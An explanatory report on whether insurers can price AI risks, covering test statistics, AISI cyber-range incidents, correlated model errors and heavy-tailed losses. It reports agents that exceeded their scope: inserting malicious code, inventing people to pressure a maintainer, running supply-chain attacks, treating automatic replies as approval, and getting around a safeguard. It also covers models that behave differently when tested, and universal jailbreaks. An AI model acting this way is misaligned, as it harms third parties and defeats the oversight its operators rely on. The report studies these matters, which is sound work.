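Even if an AI model's attacks almost always succeed, a firm's yearly chance of a loss also depends on how often it is attacked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted weakness, and set AI models the task of taking over its research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The 95% interval for its success rate is 76% to 100%.

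Conditions in the test also differed from those in a real firm. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment, because the models' safeguards were switched off for the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team was responding to alerts, one of Windows' protective features was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved the models' results.

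Testing a system can't measure how many attacks will be attempted, because that depends on the attackers. An insurer could count past attempts in its policyholders' logs, but the number can change as attackers' costs change. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, compared with $429 for a successful run by its predecessor. A criminal who pays 60% less per attack can target more firms, including small ones that weren't worth attacking before.

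Attackers also respond to defences. Suppose the firm in the example installs a filter that cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.5%. If its attackers use automated tools and try twice as often, its yearly chance of a claim is back at 0.5%. They may also find a way around the filter. Zhu points to work by Carlini and Wagner showing that proposed defences for image classifiers can fail against stronger attacks than their designers tried. A red team that works through a list of known attacks will miss such attacks.

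Some of Zhu's earlier papers use game theory to model the attacker, the policyholder and the insurer together, with each reacting to the others. This is closer to how misuse works than assuming a fixed rate of attempts. But the modeller has to supply the attackers' costs and gains, and insurers know little about either.

Past data on misuse can go out of date even when the insured firm has changed nothing. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy. Engadget reports that after the test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

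### No failures in 3,000 runs

Misaligned behaviour that is serious enough to cause a claim should be rare, so testers may run a system thousands of times and see none. Statisticians have a simple rule for what such a clean record proves. If the chance of failure in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest plausible p is the one that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

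(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a million runs would still produce about 1,000 failures.

Suppose each firm's AI agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year. For a 0.1% yearly chance of a misalignment claim, no more than about one task in ten million can end in a claim. If every misaligned act led to a claim, the rule implies that an insurer would need 30 million clean runs to establish this. At $1 a run, they would cost three times the portfolio's expected annual claims. If only one misaligned act in 1,000 led to a claim, 30,000 clean runs would be enough. Again the insurer has to know how often a failure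 turns into a claim, and a test without failures provides no evidence about that.

Claims records have the same weakness. A year without a misalignment claim among 1,000 firms shows only that each firm's yearly chance of one is probably below 0.3%, which is three times the assumed 0.1%. If the true chance were 0.1%, the insurer would have a 37% chance of a year without claims.

The rule of three also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safety document for the flagship model that the company released in September. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and pointed to evidence on evaluation awareness, the ability of a model to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them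 could pass three million runs. The formula would then give an upper bound of one in a million on its failure rate in tests, but no bound on its failure rate in real use.

The bias can make the estimate too low or too high. A model may avoid forbidden actions when its surroundings look like a test, but it may also take them because it concludes that nothing around it is real, as some of Anthropic's models did when they attacked real companies. An insurer that knows a model can recognise tests therefore still doesn't know whether to raise or lower the estimate.

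### The AI Security Institute's figures

AISI has published two of the few measured rates of misaligned behaviour, both from cybersecurity tests. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks in July. The models had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it.

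Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 separate actions that AISI counted, in nine runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, this time in a simulation where language models played the surrounding computers and people, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, again with the filters off, and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

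The smallest test that would give those percentages has 48 runs per model, with 14, three and no attacks respectively. The table assumes 48 runs per model for September. A larger test would give narrower intervals.

| Test | Model | Runs | Runs with the behaviour | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, real internet | All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| July, real internet | Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
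| July, real internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| July, real internet | Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| September, simulated | GPT-6 Astra | 48 (assumed) | 14 | 29.2% | 18.2% to 43.2% |
| September, simulated | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 (assumed) | 3 | 6.3% | 2.1% to 16.8% |
| September, simulated | GPT-5.5 | 48 (assumed) | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7.4% |

The July intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts and files.

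Neither test gives a claim frequency. If a firm ran one task a day and its agent misbehaved as often as the agents in July, the firm would have about 30 incidents a year and the portfolio 30,000. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. It had chosen a hard task and permissive settings, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to exceed the task's intended scope to succeed. The agents sometimes misbehaved even without that mistake, but AISI "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" under other conditions.

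An unsanctioned action also does not always cause a loss. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 10 runs, so an insurer would have had little or nothing to pay. The September test was a simulation, so there was nobody to harm. AISI names simulation awareness as that test's main limitation, but thinks the model could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

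For an underwriter, the more useful part of the September test came when AISI changed the instructions. The testers told Astra that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but it still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. An insurer that lowers the premium because a firm requires its agent to ask for approval should check that a person answers those requests.

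Even the ranking of models changes with the test. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, describes another simulation, in which Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, about six per 10,000, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flagged cases included using a service's credentials to read workplace messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard. An insurer relying on this simulation would charge less for Astra than for Sol, but AISI's simulation would lead it to charge more.

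### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test than the number of failures. The method estimates the chance that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour, even when that chance is tiny. It can do this because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and therefore to any particular harmful answer. The paper finds that the highest of these chances rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Extending the trend gives a forecast for numbers of queries beyond those tested.

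In a simplified case, the riskiest of 1,000 queries might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest of 10,000 might have a one-in-100,000 chance. If the trend continued, the riskiest of a million queries would have a one-in-1,000 chance. Under the rule of three, all of these queries would probably have counted as clean, including those that came close to failing. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours such as seeking power and helping with dangerous chemistry.

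For an insurer, the method has the same limits as the tests it starts from. It extends a test to more queries of the same kind, but a firm's customers may ask other kinds of questions. Attackers will search for the worst query rather than find it by chance.

Somebody also has to specify the behaviour beforehand. In its later work on GPT-6 Astra, AISI looked for a kind of attack it already knew about from the summer's incidents, and it concluded that finding failures that have not occurred in earlier models is still an open problem. A forecast for one model may also be of little use in predicting the next. When GPT-5.5 was tested in the same scenarios, it completed no attacks, so there was nothing to extrapolate from, but GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in more than a quarter of its runs.

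### Pricing from few claims

Some actuaries think insurers already have the tools to price AI risks despite the shortage of claims. Szpruch and colleagues argue in *Insuring AI: Incentivising Safe and Secure Deployment of AI Workflows* (September 2025) that insurers can combine test metrics with credibility theory and Bayesian methods, both standard ways to adjust an initial estimate as claims come in.

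Credibility theory estimates the chance of a claim as a weighted average of the insurer's own claims rate and an earlier estimate. The weight on the insurer's own rate is n/(n + k), where n is the number of policy-years it has observed and k is larger the more it trusts the earlier estimate. Suppose tests suggest a 2% chance of a claim, the insurer sets k at 500, and 30 of its 1,000 insured firms claim in the first year. The 3% claims rate then gets a weight of 1,000/1,500, or two-thirds, and the new estimate is 2.67%. A Bayesian calculation starts with a range of plausible rates, each with its own probability, and uses the claims to revise those probabilities. If the starting range averages 2% and carries as much weight as 500 policy-years, the estimate is again 2.67%.

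Both methods assume that last year's claims are evidence about next year's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI changes too fast for this assumption to hold. It points out that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, and concludes that actuarial models will always lag behind and that an insurer's private claims data will soon lose its value.

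The effect on the credibility calculation can be large. If a claims record loses half its value every four months, 1,000 policy-years from a year ago count as only 125. The weight on the 3% claims rate then falls to 20%, and the estimate stays close to the original 2%. Even if the insurer kept selling 1,000 policies a year, its record would never count as more than about 480 policy-years.

But the parts of the estimate go out of date at different speeds, so a doubling in the length of tasks does not mean that claims data lose half their value. An error rate can be out of date as soon as the vendor updates the model, whereas the share of wrong answers that end in a claim depends partly on customers, contracts and courts, which change more slowly. Claims from 2025 could still be a reasonable guide to that share for a refund chatbot, though not for an agent that has since gained the authority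 to make payments. There is therefore a good case for using the existing tools for model errors, provided the insurer keeps testing. The case is much weaker for misuse and misaligned behaviour, where the tests don't provide a very reliable starting estimate.

The two sides are closer on what to do next. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to base prices on test scores, which they call quasi-actuarial data and compare with the break-in tests that cyber insurers use. Zhu is more cautious, writing that developers' evaluations of their models "do not constitute actuarial loss experience", though he values them as evidence of how losses could happen. An insurer can use scores to set prices once it can show that firms with worse scores have more claims, which requires scores and claims from the same firms.

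No single insurer is likely to collect enough incident data soon, so Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents with a common classification. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, and the US standards agency NIST to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme modelled on NASA's for aviation. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and helped to reduce deaths sharply while insurance became easier to get.

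An incident database also needs to record how much AI is used. Trout and colleagues report that firms' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If use grew as fast, the number of incidents could have quadrupled too without any change in the risk per policy. A voluntary scheme would also depend on developers reporting incidents that only they know about.

Where there are no claims, insurers can ask experts. Zhu notes that cyber insurance developed this way, with insurers relying on scenarios and measures of exposure before they had an extensive record of claims. Carpenter and colleagues discussed using expert scenarios for AI in November 2025. In its simplest form, the method breaks a loss into steps and asks experts for the chance of each. For a misalignment claim at one of the 1,000 firms, they might put the chance that its agent can move money at 50%, the chance that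 it tries to do so without authority during the year at 2%, the chance that the firm's controls fail to stop it at 20%, and the chance that the loss leads to a claim at 50%. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of a claim that year.

The method makes the assumptions visible, so an underwriter can replace the 20% with a lower figure for a firm with better controls. But mistakes multiply across the steps. If the experts are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction on the last three steps, the true chance is 0.8% or 0.0125%, and the portfolio will have eight misalignment claims a year or one every eight years. Mistakes in the same direction are quite likely, since the experts have all read about the same few incidents. An insurer that sells the cover anyway will usually add an ambiguity loading, an extra charge in the premium for the uncertainty of the estimate.

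## Testing whether losses are independent

An insurer can estimate the 2% chance of a claim exactly right and still go bankrupt if too many policyholders claim in the same year. To judge that danger, it has to know how far their losses depend on one another.

### The variance of total claims

The standard deviation of a total is roughly the typical distance between one year's total and the average. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. One policy in the portfolio has a 2% chance of paying $500,000 and otherwise pays nothing, so its variance σ² is $500,000² × 0.02 × 0.98, and its standard deviation σ is $70,000.

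For two policies, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances plus 2ρσ². The symbol ρ (rho) stands for the correlation between them, which is 0 if the firms' claims are unrelated and 1 if the firms always claim together. Among n policies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair adds 2ρσ², so:

variance of total claims = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

If claims are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is nσ². The standard deviation for 1,000 policies is then √1,000 × $70,000, or about $2.2 million, which is 22% of expected claims of $10 million. With 10,000 policies it rises to $7 million, but expected claims rise to $100 million, so the ratio falls to 7%, an example of the law of large numbers.

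A small correlation is enough to stop the standard deviation from shrinking relative to expected claims as an insurer sells more policies. The ρ term in the variance grows with the square of the number of policies, so at 1,000 policies a correlation of 0.001 doubles the variance compared with independent losses. At a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is $7.3 million (73% of expected claims) for 1,000 policies and $70 million (70%) for 10,000. With a million policies, the ratio is still 70%.

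### One model behind every policy

Correlation usually comes from a common shock. Suppose all 1,000 firms build on the same foundation model, and there is a 1% chance each year that the model fails so badly that every firm claims. In other years each firm has its usual 2% chance of a claim. A firm's overall chance of a claim is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.98%. Expected claims are $14.9 million, or $14,900 per firm, which is more than the $14,300 premium from the earlier example.

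The variance has two parts. One is the ordinary variation in the years without a shock, and the other comes from the gap between 20 claims in a normal year and 1,000 in a shock year. Counting in claims instead of dollars:

0.99 × 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99 × (1,000 − 20)² ≈ 19 + 9,508

The square root of the sum is about 98 claims, which at $500,000 each gives a standard deviation of about $49 million, 22 times the figure for independent claims and 3.3 times expected claims. Ten times as many policies would raise expected claims to $149 million and the standard deviation to $488 million, so the standard deviation would still be 3.3 times expected claims. This shock corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 in the formula, at which 1,000 policies spread the risk about as well as three independent ones.

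The insurer would probably not notice this correlation, because it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a shock, and during those years its claims would look independent. It therefore cannot measure the correlation from its own records and has to look for whatever its policyholders share. It would also need far more capital than it would estimate from its ordinary claims.

AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He thought they could not price the failure of a widely used model that led thousands of companies to claim at once. A shock year in the portfolio also costs $500 million, but every other insurer whose customers use the model would have its own shock year at the same time, and the reinsurers behind them would receive all the claims together.

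### How many firms share a model

Most model errors do not come from a common shock. A chatbot that misquotes a refund rule to one customer in March has no effect on another firm's chatbot in June, even if both run on the same model. As long as the model's error rate stays the same and the customers ask different questions, the two firms' claims are independent.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, rate hallucination, in which a model invents false information, as meeting the requirement of independent losses. They rate foundation model concentration, the reliance of many firms on a few models, as failing it. The two risks overlap, however, because a failure in a shared model may consist entirely of hallucinations. When the error rate changes at many firms at once, their losses are no longer independent.

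A model update can raise claims across many policies at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a new version doubles the portfolio's claims from model error, from 14 to 28. The standard deviation of total claims then rises from $2.2 million to $3.1 million. With 10,000 policies, the standard deviation would be about 21% of expected claims, three times the ratio for independent claims, but an insurer could absorb that much variation.

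In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then reversed it about a week later because users found that it even reinforced people's delusions. Trout and colleagues use the case to show how one company's decision can affect everyone who builds on its model. They add that firms' risks can also shift together when a provider retires a model that many of them rely on.

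The report also cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. Its lead organisation sells AI insurance, but this figure is unlikely to help sales. Suppose the three providers split 800 of the portfolio's 1,000 firms equally, and each provider has an independent 1% chance of total failure. The standard deviation is then about $23 million, half the figure for a single shared model and ten times the figure for independent claims. A failure at any one provider would cause about 267 claims, costing $133 million.

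Even this may be optimistic, because firms that use different models can share other suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of cloud computing, and nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same models, cloud companies or data sources.

Even firms with no supplier in common are subject to the same courts. An appeal ruling that widened companies' liability for what their chatbots say would raise the expected cost of thousands of policies at once. According to Trout and colleagues, unforeseen changes in legal doctrine were part of the reason the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s.

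### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The $23 million figure assumes that the three providers fail independently. One way to test that assumption is to compare the mistakes of different models, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did for over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

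Later tests in other fields also found that models' errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best single model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters.

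Programs are a better guide for an insurer, because one bug can cause losses at every firm that encounters it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), agents from several vendors wrote 48 programs to the same specification for a missile-launch decision. Each program first passed 200 test cases. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. The experiment repeated one from 1986, in which programs written separately by people also failed together far more often than independence would predict.

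A firm might still get some protection by having several models check one another. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems, and 66% of the pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five solutions raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five came from the same model, the share was 24%. Changing the instructions made almost no difference. Voting worked better for Ron and colleagues, whose groups of three programs failed about a third as often as single programs. An insurer could reasonably give a discount to a firm that uses several models, but a much smaller one than independence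 would justify.

The studies disagree about which models to combine. Kim and colleagues found that better models resemble each other more when they are wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways. They measured different things, since two models can fail on the same input without giving the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a way to choose that needs no access to a model's internals. Tieman and Markou collected ordinary text from 38 models and used a compression program to estimate how many patterns each pair shared. They then measured how often the models in each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement fell by about half, from 0.167 among the most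 similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, which is still above chance.

Some evidence suggests that correlated errors are a smaller problem. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, though a group of eight weaker models averaged 0.90. The same two families had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study, so the correlation depends heavily on the task.

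The measured correlation between models also depends on the researcher's assumptions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But the apparent correlation also vanished when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a good deal in common. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look difficult. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data are not enough to tell whether models agree because they share blind spots or because some questions are harder.

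Insurers have less need than researchers to know why different AI models fail on the same questions. If every model gets a question wrong because it is hard, switching providers protects a firm no better than if the models had copied one another.

An insurer also cannot use any of these correlations as ρ in the variance formula, because they describe two models answering the same question, and ρ is the correlation between two firms' claims in the same year. Two chatbots that always fail on the same questions still produce unrelated claims if their customers ask about different things. The shared mistakes matter when many customers ask the same thing in the same week. For example, if a tax rule changes after the models' training ended, models from all three providers may give the old rule to thousands of taxpayers at once.

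### An attack that works everywhere

Some losses from misuse are nearly as independent as burglaries. The thieves who imitated Arup's staff on a video call had to study one company and deceive particular people, and their success made no other company easier to rob that day. Losses from attacks on AI systems themselves are less independent, because someone who finds a prompt that defeats a widely used model's safeguards can use it against every firm that runs the model, and so can anyone they tell.

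Trout and colleagues list several possible sources of correlated losses. Researchers have demonstrated universal jailbreaks, inputs that override the safeguards of many models, and injected instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. The Model Context Protocol, which most agent systems use to connect to outside tools, can also have flaws. One vulnerability affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce software and could have exposed confidential customer records.

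The number of claims depends heavily on how quickly vendors block a new method of misuse. In the earlier example, each firm faces 50 attempts a year and the portfolio has five claims. Suppose a new method raises the success rate from 1% to 50% at every firm. If vendors block it in two weeks, each firm faces about two attempts in that time, and the portfolio has about ten extra claims. If they take six months, it has about 125. If attackers respond by trying ten times as often, the portfolio has nearly 100 extra claims even when the repair takes only two weeks.

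So far the repairs have been quick. Security researchers found most of the known vulnerabilities before criminals did, and Trout and colleagues report no major loss from a universal vulnerability. They argue that rapid patching is an underrated benefit of a technology whose makers rebuild much of it every few months. When firms use a model through its provider's servers, the provider can send a fix to every customer through the same channel that can spread a bad update. Firms that run an openly available model on their own machines have to install the fix themselves, and some will be slow.

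### Copies of the same agent

Every copy of a model runs on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. If training leaves a model inclined to get around access controls that block its task, every copy has that inclination. Firms using the model differ only in how often they put it in situations that bring the behaviour out.

The 0.1% yearly chance of a misalignment claim can describe two different portfolios. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays one claim a year on average, with a standard deviation of $500,000. If they depend entirely on a shared situation, it pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $500 million in the other, with a standard deviation of about $16 million.

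If the true chance of a claim were 0.1%, the portfolio with independent claims would go five years without one less than 1% of the time. An insurer that saw five such years could reasonably conclude that the chance was lower and cut its price. With fully shared claims, five years without a claim would be more than 99% likely at the same 0.1%, so the insurer would learn little about whether its estimate was right.

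Real copies of a model can act differently in the same situation. In the AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, although the weights and the task were the same each time. Each answer is partly random, and small differences early in a task can change what an agent does later. But if a similar situation arose at all 1,000 firms and each attack led to a claim, the insurer would still receive about 290 claims.

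Agents can also influence one another, which ordinary errors cannot do. Many agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, though they all belonged to one operator. Trout and colleagues describe a weaker form of influence from early 2023, when users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found the posts through its own web searches, and this unplanned loop made the character easier to bring out in later conversations. More recently, agents belonging to different people have talked and worked together without supervision for at least nine days on social networks built for them.

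None of this has yet caused a large insured loss, and Trout and colleagues concede that the odd behaviour has not lasted long. They also estimate that at most 50 people in the world study failures among interacting agents full time. An insurer that covers agents at many firms has no good estimate of how likely those agents are to misbehave together.

### How a model failure differs from a hurricane

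Insurers already cover correlated losses. A hurricane can damage thousands of insured houses in one night, and insurers stay solvent by limiting how many houses they cover on one coast and buying reinsurance for the rest. Leung and colleagues argue that this approach depends on features that foundation model failures lack.

A hurricane forms regardless of what insurers or homeowners do, and meteorologists give it a name and dates that a contract can refer to. An AI model can fail because its provider released a routine update that made it worse at one class of question, or because of a weakness in the provider's servers. Leung and colleagues also mention a regulator ordering a model off the market, which is closer to a hurricane because the order has a date and comes from outside the provider. When an update makes answers slightly worse, the failure may have no recognisable beginning. If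 the insurer then receives 60 claims over four months, it may be unable to show whether they are one event or 60 separate accidents, and its reinsurance may pay only if they are one event.

Hurricanes also have a scale of severity. Wind speed and flood depth predict damage reasonably well, and engineers can calibrate those predictions against decades of records. Nobody has a comparable scale for AI model failures. A small change in a model's answers about drug doses that nobody notices for a month could cost more than a ten-hour outage that every user notices.

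Shared AI risks don't follow geography, which makes it harder for an insurer to limit its exposure in advance. An insurer that covers too many houses in Florida can see the concentration on a map and sell more policies in Norway. But a law firm in Leeds and a clinic in Ohio might use the same model, and neither location nor industry would show that they share a risk. The insurer has to ask each firm which models it uses, and a firm that buys software with a model inside it may not know.

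AI losses are in one respect easier to limit than storm losses, because a provider can reverse an update within hours and a firm can switch to another model.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Leung and colleagues name the SolarWinds compromise of 2020 as the closest parallel. Attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to widely used network software. The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is closer, because it involved no attacker. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty file in a routine update, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed and could not restart. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then, on Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million machines had failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

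The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 resembled the portfolio's common shock in most ways. A supplier caused it by accident, it was not confined to one region, and it hit customers in unrelated industries at the same time. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that it disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and cost them $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft.

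Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover only 10% to 20% of that $5.4 billion, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, put the worldwide insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, or about 3% to 10% of a year's cyber premiums. The loss was large for cyber insurers but did not threaten their solvency.

Much of the gap came from policy terms. Many policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, so a firm that had its machines running again by the afternoon had nothing to claim. Large companies also had deductibles in the millions of dollars, and many small firms had no cyber cover. Fewer than 1% of Windows machines crashed, because most computers did not run CrowdStrike's software. The three largest AI providers have a much bigger share of their market.

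It also helped to contain the loss that the failure was obvious. Computers crashed, so everyone knew within minutes that something was wrong and within hours what to do about it. The outage is therefore good evidence of what might happen if a model became unavailable. It is much weaker evidence of what might happen if a model kept running and gave bad answers, or if agents misused their access while appearing to work normally.

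### When a shared failure produces few claims

The assumption that every firm in the portfolio claims in a common shock is extreme. The table keeps the 1% yearly chance of a shock and changes only the share of the 1,000 firms that claim when it happens.

| Share of firms that claim in a shock year | Claims cost in that year | Expected yearly claims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no different from other years) | $10 million | $10.0 million | $2.2 million |
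| 5% | $25 million | $10.2 million | $2.7 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $10.4 million | $4.6 million |
| 50% | $250 million | $12.4 million | $24.0 million |
| 100% | $500 million | $14.9 million | $48.8 million |

The shock is barely noticeable if one firm in 20 claims, but it outweighs everything else if one in two does. An insurer therefore learns more by estimating the share of firms that would claim than by refining the 1% figure.

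The share would probably be well below 100%. The same fault might embarrass a firm that uses the model to draft marketing copy but cost $500,000 at a firm that uses it to approve payments. A firm whose staff check every payment would catch errors that another firm lets through. Firms also move to new versions at different times, and a provider usually offers several kinds of model that fail in different ways, such as a small fast one and a slower one that reasons at length. Trout and colleagues say that most developers of AI applications keep a backup ready with a second provider.

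A backup is useful only if somebody knows to switch to it. It works well for outages, which AI services have had often. On 10 June 2025, for example, ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers failed intermittently for much of the day. No wave of insurance claims is known to have followed. Trout and colleagues observe that model providers are still less reliable than the big cloud companies, so firms that depend on these providers have had practice in coping with outages.

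Leung and colleagues say their view would be weakened if a serious failure at a provider caused widespread losses without disrupting the insurance market, because correlation would then be a smaller problem than underwriters fear. The CrowdStrike outage was such a failure in ordinary software, and AI outages so far have not caused widespread losses. For a model that becomes unavailable, a share of 5% or 10% is therefore more plausible than 50%.

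Nobody has comparable experience of a widely used model that keeps running while making errors. A backup would stay idle because nothing had triggered it, and a waiting period would not reduce a claim for bad advice. Differences in how firms use the model and how people check its output would still limit the number of claims, but each week the errors went unnoticed would give more firms a chance to suffer a loss. An insurer could shorten that time by watching for similar complaints across all its policyholders, which no single firm can do.

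## Finding the largest possible loss

A single claim can ruin an insurer if it is large enough, even when no other policyholder claims that year. To rule this out, an insurer has to estimate how much one event could cost everyone it harms, and how much of that the insurer would have to pay. Leung and colleagues include policy limits in their condition that the maximum loss be bounded. That makes sense for an insurer, but it combines two amounts that can differ by billions of dollars.

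### What the event costs and what the insurer pays

So far every claim in the portfolio of 1,000 firms has cost exactly $500,000. Suppose instead that $500,000 is the policy limit, and that a court finds one firm liable for $30 million of harm done by its AI system. The insurer pays $500,000 and the firm owes the other $29.5 million. The insurer would still pay only $500,000 if the harm were $3 billion.

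Policies usually have two limits. A per-claim limit caps the payment for one error or wrongful act, and an aggregate limit caps the total for the policy period, usually a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a technology company with a per-claim limit of $5 million that suffers a data breach affecting 100,000 customers. If the customers file 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million, because all 50 arise from the same breach.

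An insurer whose policies all have aggregate limits can find its largest possible loss from one event by estimating how many policies the event would trigger, without estimating the harm it would cause.

### Losses with a heavy tail

Limits matter most when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but frequent enough to account for most of the average loss. Actuaries often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where α is the tail index. A lower tail index means a heavier tail.

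Suppose that claims start at $1 million and have a tail index of 0.8. Half of them are below $2.4 million, and 16% exceed $10 million. Each tenfold increase in size makes claims only 6.3 times rarer, so each tenfold range of sizes adds more to the average than the one before. Claims between $1 million and $10 million add $2.3 million, those between $10 million and $100 million add $3.7 million, and those between $100 million and $1 billion add $5.9 million. The additions keep growing, so the average claim is infinite.

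A limit makes the average finite again. With a limit of L million dollars, the insurer's expected payment per claim, also in millions, is:

1 + ∫₁ᴸ x^(−0.8) dx = 5L^0.2 − 4

The 1 is the first million, since every claim costs at least that much. The integral adds each further million, multiplied by the probability that a claim reaches it.

| Policy limit | Expected payment per claim | Share of claims above the limit |
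|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $5.5 million | 7.6% |
| $50 million | $6.9 million | 4.4% |
| $300 million | $11.6 million | 1.0% |
| $1 billion | $15.9 million | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | $32.2 million | 0.04% |
| None | Infinite | None |

With a tail index of 2, by contrast, the average claim would be $2 million without a limit and $1.98 million with a $50 million limit. The choice of limit would therefore have little effect on the insurer's expected costs.

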